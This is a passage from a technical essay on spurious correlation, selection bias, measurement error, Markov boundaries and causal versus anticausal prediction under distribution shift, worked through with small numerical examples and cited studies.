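Here C₁ is hidden and C₂ is observed. The best estimate of C₁ is (X + C₂)/2, so the regression gives a weight of 1/2 to the proxy X and 3/2 to C₂, whose true effect is 1. The risk again falls from 2 to 1.5. Relying on a non-causal feature can therefore raise the weight on a cause as well as lower it.

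An earlier value of the target can also be a proxy. If an unrecorded influence on a shop's sales persists from month to month, last month's sales carry information about this month's noise. Fan and Liao mention a harder case, in which the earlier value also causes the present one. The persistent influence is then a hidden common cause of a causal feature and the target, which violates the central assumption.

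The hidden cause may be the environment. Suppose one hospital uses an unusual scanner and admits patients who are sicker in ways the records miss. The look of the scan then carries information about the outcome in the pooled data, though it may carry none within any one hospital. *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (2024) attributes spurious correlation to this kind of mixing and represents it with a latent common cause. This is too narrow as a general account, because the colour in Colored MNIST is an effect of the label, and selection needs no common cause. The hospital example also violates the assumption that Y depends on its causes in the same way everywhere, unless the inputs include the hospital.

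### Selection into the sample

ε → S ← X₂

Here S records whether a case enters the data set. Epidemiologists call a common effect of two variables a collider, and restricting the data to certain values of a collider can make its causes dependent even if they are independent in the population. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Suppose ear infections and throat infections occur independently. A patient at the clinic who has no ear infection is still more likely than other patients there to have a throat infection, because they must have come for some other reason.

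For example, suppose ε and X₂ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and selection keeps only the cases with at least one +1. The three remaining combinations are equally common. ε is always +1 when X₂ is −1, but it averages 0 when X₂ is +1, because its two values are then equally common. The average of ε therefore falls by 1 as X₂ rises by 2, a slope of −1/2. Using X₂ to predict ε lowers the unexplained variance of the noise in the selected sample from 8/9 to 2/3. If X₁ plays no part in selection, it keeps its weight of 1, and the only other change is to the intercept.

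Data on the coronavirus pandemic passed through many such filters. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, point out that studies of risk factors drew on hospital patients, people who took a test and volunteers. According to *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, early testing data overrepresented severe cases, because hospitals tested their patients, and healthcare workers, because they were tested often. Among the people tested, healthcare workers were therefore less likely than others to have severe disease, so the job seemed to protect them. A model trained by ERM to predict severity from these data would likewise treat healthcare work as a sign of milder disease.

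In the testing data, the target itself affects selection, which can also distort the relation between the target and its causes. Suppose Y = X₁ + ε, where X₁ and ε are each +1 or −1, and we keep only cases where Y is not negative. The same three combinations remain, now with X₁ in place of X₂. The slope of ε on X₁ is −1/2, so the slope of Y on X₁ is 1/2 instead of 1. The calculation with X₂ therefore requires selection to depend on a component of the noise, such as an unrecorded cause, rather than on Y as a whole.

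These effects have long been known in hospital samples, where *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls them Berkson's bias. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue in *Collider scope* that researchers still underestimate them in large cohort studies. Many accept that an unrepresentative sample gives the wrong prevalence of a disease but assume that it still gives the right associations between variables. The calculation above shows why those associations can be wrong too.

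### A badly measured cause

X₁ ← C → X₂, with C → Y

- Y = C + u
- X₁ = C + w
- X₂ = C + v

Suppose C is a patient's long-term blood pressure, and X₁ and X₂ are readings taken on two different days. Only C affects the outcome Y, and nobody observes C. If we treat X₁ as the cause, the best predictor from it alone is X₁/2, with a risk of 1.5. The remainder, Y − X₁/2, still contains part of C, so it is correlated with X₂. Regression on both readings gives each a weight of 1/3 and lowers the risk to 1.33. Without the error w in X₁, X₁ would equal C and X₂ would get no weight.

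Psychologists face this problem when they ask whether a new questionnaire measures something that an existing one does not. The standard test is whether the new score improves a regression that already contains the old one. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that measurement error can make this test give false positives in almost every case. The error rates are highest when samples are large and the measures are moderately reliable.

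In the two-reading example, if both errors have variance ω, adding the second reading lowers the risk by ω/((1 + ω)(2 + ω)). This gain is zero when measurement is perfect, because the second reading then repeats the first, and it approaches zero when both readings are nearly all error. It peaks at ω ≈ 1.4, where each reading contains a good deal of both signal and error. A larger sample makes the gain easier to detect, but does not help to show that the second reading measures something new.

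### Is "spurious" the right word?

A second blood pressure reading has the same causal relation to the outcome as the first, so it is not really a spurious predictor. Calling one reading the cause and the other a shortcut would be arbitrary.

*Challenges of Big Data Analysis* uses "spurious correlation" to mean a correlation that arises by chance when there are very many variables, and contrasts it with endogeneity, where the correlation with the noise is genuine. None of the four situations involves a spurious correlation in this sense, because the correlations persist however many cases we collect in the same way.

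Arjovsky and colleagues instead call a correlation spurious if we don't expect it to last. By this definition, the second reading's relation to the outcome would become spurious if the clinic were about to replace its device with a faulty one, but so would the first reading's. Both relations can also change while the device stays the same. In a population where C has variance 4 instead of 1, the best weight on the first reading alone is 4/5 instead of 1/2, and the best weights on both readings together are 4/9 each.

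Zuo and Wang call non-causal associations "spurious" but argue that a predictor should sometimes use them. A proxy helps while its link to the missing cause holds, but can do harm when that link breaks. "Proxy" is therefore a better word for the second reading and the river gauge, at least until there is reason to doubt the link. "Spurious" suits the selection example better because the relation does not exist outside the selected sample.

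### The same data from different graphs

The pooled data often cannot tell us which of these situations produced a correlation. The hidden common cause example gave weights of 1 and 1/2 and a risk of 1.5. Now consider two other systems, in both of which no variable is hidden:

- X₂ is a cause: Y = X₁ + ½X₂ + u′, where X₂ has variance 2 and u′ has variance 1.5.
- X₂ is an effect: Y = X₁ + ε and X₂ = ½(Y − X₁) + η, where ε has variance 2 and η has variance 1.5.

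If all the variables are normal, the three systems have the same joint distribution of X₁, X₂ and Y, so pooled regression gives the same fit for each and no amount of pooled data can distinguish them. Yet if we intervene to set X₂, Y responds only in the system where X₂ is a cause. Pooled data may therefore not show whether a feature is causal. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* makes a related point about imperfect measures of diet and blood pressure: confounding, mediation and merely correlated predictors can all produce the same correlation matrix.

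Environment labels and further assumptions sometimes make it possible to identify how a non-causal feature became tied to the label. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) studies three ways this can happen with an attribute of an image: the label causes the attribute, the two share a cause, or selection links them. In the paper's graphs, if the label causes the attribute, the causal features are independent of the attribute given the label. If the label and the attribute share a cause, the causal features are independent of the attribute without conditioning on the label. Such differences can identify the mechanism when every attribute is observed and all those tied to the label are tied to it in the same way.

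The test fails if the causal features are distributed differently across environments, as when more women attend one hospital than another. Someone who knows how the data arose must then identify the mechanism. The mechanism matters for training because many methods force a model's internal representation to satisfy one fixed independence condition. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single condition of this kind is right for all the mechanisms, so any method built on one will fail on some data set.

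### Two cases that correlation with the noise gets wrong

Two small extensions of the running example, with all variances equal to 1, show that ERM can absorb a feature that is uncorrelated with the noise and leave out one that is correlated with it.

Suppose X₂ also has an effect, X₃ = X₂ + η₃, so that the graph is X₁ → Y → X₂ → X₃. The covariance of X₃ with ε is 1, the same as that of X₂. If the model uses only X₁ and X₃, X₃ gets a weight of 1/3 and lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67. If the model also uses X₂, X₃ gets no weight, because it is only X₂ with extra noise. This holds only when X₂ is recorded exactly. If X₂ is recorded with a measurement error of variance 1, the recorded X₂ and X₃ are equally good measurements of the true X₂, and each gets a weight of 0.2.

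If we drop X₃ and give X₂ a further cause, X₄, then X₂ = Y + X₄ + η. X₄ is connected with Y only in that both affect X₂, so it is uncorrelated with the noise. Without X₄, the regression gives X₂ a weight of 1/3, since ε accounts for only a third of the variance of X₂ − X₁, and the risk is 0.67. Like the technician's record of the sensor error, X₄ makes the measurement of the noise more accurate, because the regression can subtract it from X₂. With X₄ included, the weight on X₂ rises to 1/2, X₄ gets −1/2, and the risk falls to 0.5.

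Fan and colleagues also count variables correlated with an endogenous input. This adds X₄ but does not exclude X₃. The deciding factor is whether an input adds information about Y when all the other inputs are known.

### The Markov boundary

The Markov boundary of Y is the smallest set of inputs such that, once we know their values, Y is independent of every other input. In a causal graph without hidden common causes, it consists of Y's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. If we combine the two extensions, with X₃ as an effect of X₂ and X₄ as a further cause, the boundary is X₁, X₂ and X₄.

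Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* that predicting Y from its Markov boundary achieves the lowest possible squared error, and that every other set of inputs that does so contains the boundary. They assume that the data show no independence beyond what the graph implies, which rules out exact cancellations. They also assume that each boundary variable carries information about the average of Y given the rest, not only about its spread. Under these conditions, a flexible model fitted by ERM to unlimited data relies on the whole boundary, and the causes of Y are only part of it. When Y has no effects among the inputs, the causes contain all the information the inputs have about Y.

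With a hidden common cause, a smallest sufficient set still exists, but its members need not be causes of Y, effects of Y or other causes of Y's effects. In the earlier example, the set is X₁ and X₂. An algorithm that assumed no hidden variables could wrongly classify X₂ as a cause of Y, because the data are fully consistent with X₂ causing Y.

Wan and colleagues tested whether knowing the boundary improves prediction. They generated 3,450 synthetic prediction tasks, each with 40 to 1,000 inputs and 1,000 examples. Within each task, the training and test data came from the same causal graph, so the results concern accuracy with limited data, not robustness to shift. Restricting a model to the true boundary lowered its typical error by a median of 35% for ridge regression, 24% for a neural network, 4% for the tree-based method XGBoost and 2% for the lasso. XGBoost and the lasso already do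 much of the input selection themselves. The median reductions were 12% for TabPFN and 18% for TabICL, which are networks pre-trained on millions of synthetic tables.

The gain comes from estimating fewer coefficients. For least squares with normal inputs, n examples and noise variance σ², using p inputs that include the boundary adds σ²p/(n − p − 1) to the expected squared error. With 1,000 examples, a boundary of 30 inputs adds about 0.03σ², while a full set of 600 adds about 1.5σ².

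Outside a simulation, the boundary has to be estimated from data, and this worked much less well. Wan and colleagues tried three standard discovery methods. GES finished fewer than a tenth of the tasks with 80 inputs and none with 100. Grow-Shrink and HITON-MB reached 200 inputs, still short of the wide tables where the true boundary helps most. At 200 inputs, the sets that Grow-Shrink selected beat the full set in 98.9% of tasks for ridge regression but in only 37.4% for TabPFN. HITON-MB's sets beat the full set in at most 5% of the TabPFN tasks at any size.

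One reason is that leaving out a member of the boundary usually does more harm than adding a redundant input. A redundant input increases the sampling error, which more data will reduce, whereas leaving out a member removes information permanently. HITON-MB made few false inclusions, but with 200 inputs it found fewer than half of the boundary's members. Wan and colleagues also compared the full boundary with a set containing only the direct causes and effects of Y. With 200 to 800 inputs, TabPFN did 10.8 to 20.9 percentage points better on the full boundary. The two sets differ only in inputs like X₄, which carry no information about the target unless the model is also given the effect they share with it.

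## Causes, effects and the stability of prediction

With unlimited data, empirical risk minimisation relies on every input in the Markov boundary, including both causes and effects of the target. Whether this does harm depends on which of these inputs keep the same relation to the target in new environments. There is a good argument for the common view that a target's relation to its causes is more stable than its relation to its effects, but it supports a weaker conclusion than people often draw from it.

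### Two uses of "anticausal"

So far "anticausal" has described a single feature, such as X₂ in the running example. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, apply the word to a whole task. In causal prediction the inputs cause the target, as when we predict a place's temperature from its altitude. In anticausal prediction the target causes the inputs. Their example is recognising handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 leads to the hand movements that produce the image.

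Many tasks involve predicting from both causes and effects. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a disease from both risk factors, such as smoking, and symptoms. The running example is also mixed, since X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Labelling a whole task causal or anticausal can therefore hide this mix. When Schölkopf and colleagues sorted classification data sets by causal direction, they put a data set in the anticausal group if even one feature was an effect of the class.

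In a purely anticausal task, such as recognising digits from images, the advice to use only causal features is useless. No input causes the target, so X_C is empty and the causal predictor is the average of Y. All the variation in Y then counts as noise, and everything a classifier learns from the pixels is information about that noise. To be robust, the classifier has to use effects that have a stable relation to the digit, such as the shape of the stroke, and ignore others, such as the colour of the ink.

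### From mechanisms to stability

Take a system in which the causes X_C affect the target Y, and Y affects the features X_E. If there are no hidden common causes, and X_C affects X_E only through Y, the joint distribution splits into three factors:

P(X_C, Y, X_E) = P(X_C) · P(Y | X_C) · P(X_E | Y).

The first premise of the argument is that real distributions are products of mechanisms. Each factor in the product is a mechanism, which gives the distribution of some variables given their direct causes.

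The same distribution has other factorisations, such as P(X_E) · P(Y | X_E) · P(X_C | Y), and data from one environment fit both equally well. The difference shows when the environment changes. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) compares weather stations in Austria and Switzerland, which are at different altitudes, so P(altitude) differs. P(temperature | altitude) should be similar, because the same physics makes high places cold in both countries. But the distribution of altitudes among stations with a given temperature depends on where each country put its stations, so it may differ between the two.

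The second premise is the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that changing one mechanism does not change the others and that knowing one gives no information about the others. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin genetic messages. The basic machinery may be much the same in different species even though their genomes differ, so a model of splicing could carry over from one species to another.

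This principle is an assumption about how the world usually works, and it can fail. If a hospital starts to receive more severe cases and its staff get better at treating them as a result, the change in severity has altered the mechanism from severity to outcome. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen also hypothesise that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms.

The third premise is that P(Y | X_C) is a mechanism. If the principle holds, P(Y | X_C) stays the same when either the distribution of the causes or the way Y produces its effects changes.

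The fourth is that P(Y | X_E) is not a mechanism. By Bayes' rule,

P(Y | X_E) = P(X_E | Y) · P(Y) / P(X_E).

The probability of the target Y given its effects depends on how Y produces those effects and on how common each value of Y is, so it generally changes when either changes. P(Y) in turn depends on the distribution of Y's causes, P(X_C), and on the distribution of Y given those causes, P(Y | X_C). A change anywhere in the system can therefore alter the prediction of Y from its effects.

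The table shows which predictions generally change when a single mechanism changes. Its last column follows from a formula that von Kügelgen and colleagues derive for predicting Y from causes and effects together:

P(Y | X_C, X_E) = P(Y | X_C) · P(X_E | Y) / Σ_y P(y | X_C) · P(X_E | y).

| Mechanism that changes | Y from causes | Y from effects | Y from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X_C) | same | changes | same |
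| P(Y given X_C) | changes | changes | changes |
| P(X_E given Y) | same | changes | changes |

P(X_C) does not appear in the formula. A model that combines a patient's risk factors with their symptoms therefore needs no adjustment when it is used in a region with more smokers, even though some of its inputs are effects of the disease.

P(Y | X_C) therefore has fewer ways to change than the alternatives, but this does not mean that it never changes. The table also does not show how often each mechanism changes or how large the resulting errors are.

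### A diagnostic test and the running example

Suppose a test detects 90% of the people who have a disease and gives a false positive for 10% of those who don't. These rates describe P(X_E | Y), the mechanism from disease to test result. A patient wants to know the positive predictive value, the probability of disease after a positive result.

A clinic tests 1,000 people, half of whom have a disease. The test is positive for 450 of the 500 who are ill and 50 of the 500 who are healthy, so 450 of the 500 positive results are correct, a positive predictive value of 0.9. Among 1,000 people in a town where a tenth have the disease, the test is positive for 90 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are healthy, and the value is 0.5. The test's error rates are the same in both places, but a person who tests positive in the town is much less likely to be ill. A worse test would also lower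 the value. At 50% prevalence, doubling the false positive rate to 20% lowers it from 0.9 to 0.82.

Adding a cause of the disease as a predictor can remove the prediction's dependence on prevalence. Suppose that half of all smokers and a tenth of all non-smokers have the disease, and that smoking affects the test only through the disease. After a positive result, the probability of disease is 0.9 for a smoker and 0.5 for a non-smoker, wherever they live. Someone who knows only the test result has to average over the two groups, so the positive predictive value is 0.69 in a town where a quarter of people smoke and 0.86 in a town where three quarters do.

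The running example behaves in much the same way. The slope of a regression of Y on X₂ alone is the covariance of the two, 2σ², divided by the variance of X₂, 2σ² + 1. Arjovsky and colleagues write this as

σ² / (σ² + 1/2).

The slope is 0.17 when σ² = 0.1, 0.67 when σ² = 1, 0.95 when σ² = 10 and 0.98 when σ² = 20. The mechanism of X₂ is the same in every case, with X₂ equal to Y plus a disturbance of variance 1. The more Y varies, the smaller the disturbance's share of the variation in X₂, so X₂ becomes a better guide to Y and the best slope increases.

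Since σ² sets the variance of both X₁ and ε, changing it alters two mechanisms at once. To separate them, let X₁ have variance a and ε have variance b. The slope on X₂ alone becomes (a + b)/(a + b + 1), which depends on both variances. The regression on both features has weights 1/(b + 1) for X₁ and b/(b + 1) for X₂, which depend only on b. With b = 1, these weights stay at 1/2 each however much X₁ varies, while the slope on X₂ alone rises from 0.67 at a = 1 to 0.91 at a = 9. This agrees with the first row of the table.

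The two-feature fit in the running example is therefore unstable because the variance of ε, which is part of the target's own mechanism, changes between environments. The average of Y given X₁ stays the same, but the range of likely values around each prediction changes.

With a yes-or-no target, the average determines the whole distribution, so the distribution can't change while the average stays the same. If the rate of label flips in Colored MNIST dropped from 25% to 10%, the expected label for an image of a 7 would rise from 0.75 to 0.9. The more likely label would stay the same, but a model that still reported a probability of 0.75 would be wrong.

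### Semi-supervised learning as a test

Schölkopf and colleagues tested the principle of independent mechanisms indirectly, through semi-supervised learning, where a method learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The unlabelled examples improve only our knowledge of P(X). If X causes Y, the principle implies that P(X) contains no information about P(Y | X), so the unlabelled examples should not help.

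If the label Y causes the input X, the distribution of X carries information about how to predict Y from X. For example, inputs from two classes often form two clusters, and the gap between them is a sensible guess for the class boundary even when most of the points are unlabelled.

They took three published comparisons of methods with and without unlabelled data and sorted the data sets by causal direction, without running new experiments. In one group, some feature was an effect of the target or shared an unobserved cause with it, and in another the features were mainly causes of the target. Self-training, the second method in the table, uses a classifier's own predictions on unlabelled examples as further training labels.

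| Methods and data | Causal data sets | Anticausal or confounded data sets |
|---|---|---|
| 11 methods, 8 classification data sets | no significant gain on the only one | gains on most |
| Self-training with 6 base classifiers, 26 classification data sets | no significant gain on 3 | gains on several |
| Co-regularised least squares, 31 regression data sets | usually little gain on 9 (p = 0.65) | lower error on all 7 (p = 0.016) |

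The pattern fits the prediction, but the evidence on the causal side is thin because the two classification comparisons together contain only four causal data sets. The sorting was also subjective, although the regression data were sorted before the analysis. In the first comparison, the semi-supervised methods were not extensions of the baseline classifiers, and they could use the test inputs during training, which may help whatever the causal direction. The second comparison avoids both problems.

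The regression result is the clearest. The p-value of 0.016 for the seven anticausal data sets is the smallest that the two-sided test can give with that many data sets. The nine causal data sets, with a p-value of 0.65, gave no good evidence of a benefit, though this does not rule one out. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen report similar findings from later work on natural language.

Even a perfect result would support only the part of the principle that concerns information. A data set can show that P(X) carries no information about P(Y | X) in one environment, but P(Y | X) may still be different in the next. The stability of prediction depends on the part about influence, and testing that part requires data from several environments.

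Theory also gives the asymmetry some support. In *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022) analyse a model with labelled data from an old environment and unlabelled data from a new one. In causal learning, the unlabelled data do not reduce the excess risk, which is the extra loss compared with the best possible predictor. In anticausal learning, the excess risk typically falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of unlabelled examples, because every parameter that matters for predicting Y also affects the distribution of X. The analysis assumes that the distribution families are known in advance, which is rarely true of photographs or medical records.

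Mixed tasks offer another way to use unlabelled data. Risk factors lead to symptoms through the disease, so a patient's risk factors and symptoms carry information about that path even without a diagnosis. Von Kügelgen and colleagues fit one model to labelled patients and to unlabelled pairs of risk factors and symptoms. On synthetic data, it made significantly fewer errors than a model trained only on the labelled examples. Their method needs the causal graph in advance.

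### When the target's own mechanism changes

The principle allows P(Y | X_C) to change. Wu and colleagues state that, in causal learning, labelled data from the old environment reduce the excess risk in the new one only if P(Y | X) is the same in both. If it has changed, unlabelled data from the new environment can't reveal the change, so somebody has to collect new labels.

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen compare the share of confirmed Covid-19 cases that ended in death in Italy and in China in early 2020. The share was higher in Italy overall because Italian cases were older, but it was lower in Italy within every age group. Because the risk of death at a given age differed between the countries, a model that used age alone would have been wrong in at least one of them, although age is surely a cause.

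An incomplete list of causes is one likely source of such differences, since a change in an omitted cause looks like a change in P(Y | X_C). Recording more causes strengthens the case for a stable mechanism, but we rarely know that the list is complete.

A change in P(Y | X_C) also alters the prediction from effects, as the table shows, but the errors of the two predictors may differ greatly in size. Suppose an omitted cause raises Y by 5 in a new environment of the running example, so that Y = X₁ + 5 + ε. The causal predictor still predicts X₁ and is too low by 5 on average. The pooled fit gives a weight of 15/16 to X₂, which rises by 5 along with Y, so its predictions are too low by only 5/16 on average. Similarly, a symptom can be evidence that a disease has become more common, even if nobody recorded the reason.

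The rules for valid interventions exclude this case because they require the average of Y given its direct causes to stay the same. Whether the causal predictor does best in the worst case therefore depends on which changes we allow. Someone who expects omitted causes to shift, but expects the mechanism that produces X₂ to stay the same, has good reason to keep X₂ in the predictor.

### When the effects are the stable part

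In the diagnostic example, P(X_E | Y) was the same in the clinic and the town, and only the prevalence differed. This is label shift, where P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. Schölkopf and colleagues also use an older name, prior probability shift. In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. Label shift is natural when the target causes the inputs, and covariate shift is natural when the inputs cause the target.

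Under label shift, the old fit gives the wrong probabilities but we can correct them without new labelled examples. If P′(Y) is the new distribution of the target, Bayes' rule gives

P′(Y | X) = P(X | Y) · P′(Y) / Σ_y P(X | y) · P′(y).

The mechanism P(X | Y) comes from the old data. P′(Y) may come from a survey, or sometimes from unlabelled inputs. In the diagnostic example, if the prevalence is π, a share q = 0.1 + 0.8π of all tests is positive. If 18% of the tests in the new town are positive, then π = (0.18 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.1, and Bayes' rule gives the correct positive predictive value of 0.5. This works only if different prevalences produce different shares of positive tests. If a test were positive for 30% of people whether or not they were ill, the share of positive tests could not be used to estimate the prevalence.

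An effect can be an excellent feature if the way the target produces it is stable. But ERM doesn't correct for a change in prevalence by itself, and the correction requires knowing that prevalence is what changed. If 18% of tests are positive because a faulty batch gives more false positives, the same calculation yields a wrong prevalence and wrong probabilities. In the case of cows and camels, the relation between the background and the animal changes, so adjusting for the number of cows would not fix the problem.

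Correcting for prevalence can also do harm in a mixed task. In the example with smokers, a model that used both smoking and the test result was right in every town. The prevalence of the disease still varied with the number of smokers, but adjusting the model for this would count the effect of smoking twice, since the model already accounts for whether each patient smokes.

Covariate shift may need correction even though P(Y | X) is stable, because the fitted function can still change. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that a method trained on limited data may produce a simple function that fits well where most training inputs lie and poorly elsewhere. Suppose X causes Y through the fixed mechanism Y = X². If X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best straight line has a slope of 1. If X is spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best slope is 3.

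Mistaking label shift for covariate shift can make predictions much less accurate. Some methods for adapting to a new environment train a network so that its internal features have the same distribution in both environments. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a case where two classes are equally common in the old environment, but one class makes up 90% of the new environment. If the features have the same distribution in both, so do the predicted labels, and a network that predicts each class half the time in the old environment must do so in the new one too. It then gets at least 40% of the new cases wrong. (The paper gives the network's best possible accuracy as 20%, but the figures imply 60%.) When the classes are easy to tell apart, a classifier trained on the old data without adaptation would do much better.

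Features that share a hidden cause with the target, or are linked to it by selection, can be just as unstable as its effects, which is why Schölkopf and colleagues group confounded data sets with anticausal ones. Ruling out that a feature is an effect of the target therefore doesn't make it reliable. Its reliability depends on which mechanisms relate it to the target and whether they will change.

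### Is image classification causal or anticausal?

Researchers disagree about whether object recognition is a causal or an anticausal task. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, argue that most learning tasks are anticausal, including recognising objects from images, sounds or text. In an image, for example, the object causes the pixels by reflecting light into the camera, and the classifier infers the object from the pixels.

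On this view, ERM should do well on new images from the training distribution, where its statistical guarantees apply. There is no general reason to expect it to do well outside that distribution, because a direct map from effects to causes is not a mechanism. If all the 7s in the training data lack a crossbar, the classifier may not recognise a 7 that has one.

The backward map can also be more complicated than the forward one. Suppose Y is uniform between −1 and 1, and X is Y plus a disturbance that is uniform between −½ and ½. The average of X given Y is Y. The average of Y given X equals X between −½ and ½, but rises half as fast outside that range. If Y instead ranged from −2 to 2, the slope would change at ±1½. Schölkopf and colleagues use a similar example to show that the shape of the backward relation depends heavily on P(Y).

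Kilbertus and colleagues propose using the forward mechanism at prediction time. To classify a photograph of a cat, a program could render images of many objects from many angles until one matched. They claim that such a search can't be fooled if the forward model is exact. This claim is too strong, because two causes may produce the same image. A hastily written 1 and a hastily written 7 can look the same, and the search might return either.

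Arjovsky and colleagues present the opposite view in a dialogue between two invented students, Eric and Irma, at the end of their paper. Eric says that most supervised learning is causal. The labels in an image data set come from people who looked at the images, so the pixels cause the labels. Data collectors often ask several people to label each image to make the labels nearly deterministic. If annotators everywhere follow the same process, P(label | pixels) is the same in every environment and ERM has a good chance of learning it. Irma says this would explain why ERM works so well in practice. They agree that ERM can still fail when the environments contain very different images, or when the data or the model is too small.

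The two sides are partly talking about different targets. The object causes the pixels and the pixels cause the annotation:

object → pixels → annotation

Predicting the object is anticausal, while predicting the annotation is causal. When annotators almost always name the object correctly, the two targets are nearly identical in the data, so a predictor that is stable for one must be nearly stable for the other. Bayes' rule also implies that changes in prevalence have little effect on a prediction when the evidence is strong. For example, if a test detects 99.99% of cases and gives false positives for only 0.01% of healthy people, its positive predictive value is 0.9999 at 50% prevalence and still 0.9991 at 10%.

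Causal direction therefore matters most when the answer is unclear from the image. A clear photograph of a cow on a beach should be labelled "cow" whether the label records an annotator's judgement or the animal in front of the camera. The best prediction from the pixels has not changed in either case, so a network that outputs "camel" has failed to learn it. Because the noise term is close to zero here, the failure must have some other source, such as the scarcity of beaches in the training data.

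The annotation view also has a weakness, because it treats the annotators' judgement as a mechanism independent of the images, although people learned to distinguish cows from camels by seeing animals that fall into those groups. Unlabelled photographs may therefore show where annotators will put the boundary between the classes, which should not happen in causal learning. The test based on semi-supervised learning could then make an annotation task look anticausal.

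The dialogue makes an exception for medical images. If the input is an X-ray and the target is a biopsy result, nobody derived the target from the image. The tumour affects both, and the X-ray may leave considerable doubt about whether there is a tumour. How strongly a shadow on the image indicates a tumour then depends on how common tumours are, as with the positive test. A hospital could make the task causal by using a radiologist's reading of the X-ray as the target. P(reading | image) may well be more stable than P(tumour | image), but the patient needs to know about the tumour, and the doubt now lies in inferring the tumour from the reading.

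## What happens when the distribution shifts

Suppose we fit a pooled regression, fix its weights and then use it in a new environment. As before, β* holds the causal weights, β* + δ is the pooled fit, and ε = Y − β*ᵀX. Let Σ′ be the average of XXᵀ in the new environment and m′ the average of Xε. The algebra that gave the training risk also gives the difference between the two predictors' new risks:

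R′(β* + δ) − R′(β*) = δᵀΣ′δ − 2δᵀm′.

The absorbed feature does harm exactly when this excess risk is positive.

### How much the relation can weaken

Let u = δᵀX, so that the pooled fit predicts β*ᵀX + u. Here u is its estimate of the noise. The excess risk is E′[u²] − 2E′[uε], where E′ is an average over the new environment, so the pooled fit does harm when

E′[uε] / E′[u²] < 1/2.

The left-hand side is the slope from regressing the noise on its estimate without an intercept. On the training data this slope is 1, because Σδ = m, so it can fall by half before the absorbed feature starts to make predictions worse.

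If the new slope k is between 0 and 1/2, using the full estimate u does harm, but using a smaller multiple of it would help, and the best multiple is ku. Discarding the estimate is best only when k is zero.

The formula also holds when the causal predictor is wrong. In the earlier example where an omitted cause raises Y by 5, the noise averages 5, u captures most of it, and the excess risk is strongly negative. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) gives a version for nonlinear predictors. If interventions don't change the equation for Y, the risk of any predictor is the noise variance, plus the mean squared difference between the predictor and the causal function, plus a term for the covariance between that difference and the noise. The predictor can have lower risk than the causal function only if the covariance term is negative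 enough to outweigh the mean squared difference.

### Shifts in the running example

In the running example the pooled fit has weights (1/16, 15/16), so u = (15/16)(X₂ − X₁). If only σ² changes, X₂ − X₁ is still ε + η, and the prediction error is ε/16 − (15/16)η. The risk is therefore

σ²/256 + 225/256, or about σ²/256 + 0.879,

while the causal predictor's risk is σ². The pooled fit is worse only when σ² is below 15/17, far outside the training values of 10 and 20. The table gives this case and several others. Where it does not mention σ², the value is 15.

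| New environment | Risk of pooled fit | Risk of causal predictor |
|---|---|---|
| No change from σ² = 15 | 0.94 | 15 |
| σ² = 100 | 1.27 | 100 |
| σ² = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.1 |
| Variance of η rises from 1 to 17 | 15 | 15 |
| X₂ = −Y + η | 110 | 15 |
| X₂ fixed at 0 | 28.2 | 15 |
| X₂ fixed at 10 | 116 | 15 |

The best weights on X₁ and X₂ change whenever σ² does, which is what "unstable" meant in the earlier analysis. But using the pooled weights adds little risk here. At σ² = 100, the pooled fit has a risk of 1.27, compared with 0.99 for the best possible linear predictor and 100 for the causal predictor. Unstable weights are therefore weak evidence that a predictor will fail.

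Changes to the equation for X₂ are more dangerous. If X₂ becomes −Y + η, then X₂ − X₁ equals −2X₁ − ε + η. The pooled fit then adds an estimate of the noise with the wrong sign, and the fit's risk rises to about 110.

If an intervention fixes X₂ at c, the risk is about 28.2 + 0.88c², which has no upper bound. Even at c = 0, the risk is almost twice the causal predictor's, because the prediction is then X₁/16, which omits most of the cause's contribution as well as the effect's. If the second input had been ε + η instead of X₂, the cause would have kept its full weight, and setting that input to zero would have given a risk of 15.

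A stronger relation between X₂ and Y can also make predictions worse. Let X₂ = sY + η, with s = 1 in training. At σ² = 15, the pooled fit does worse than the causal predictor if s falls below about 0.30 or rises above about 1.76. Above 1.76, X₂ measures Y more precisely than in training, but the pooled fit still uses the weights it learned at s = 1, so its predictions overshoot.

### When the causal predictor has the best worst case

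None of these shifts to X₂ affects the causal predictor. Fan and colleagues formalise this for the class of distributions mentioned earlier, which preserves the average of Y given the important variables and caps both the leftover variance of Y and the mean square of every input at v. The causal predictor's worst-case risk in this class is v. Any other weights β* + δ have a worst-case risk at least v‖δ‖² higher, where ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of δ. The causal predictor is therefore the only linear predictor that minimises worst-case risk.

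The class contains a distribution in which the inputs are independent of each other and of the noise, and each input has mean zero and variance v. There m′ is zero, so by the excess-risk formula, moving away from β* only increases the risk, by v‖δ‖². If the noise also has variance v, the total risk is v + v‖δ‖². For the pooled fit in the running example, ‖δ‖² is 1.76, so its worst-case risk is at least 2.76v. The actual worst-case risk is about 5.3v, because the class also contains distributions in which X₂ is misleading about both X₁ and the noise.

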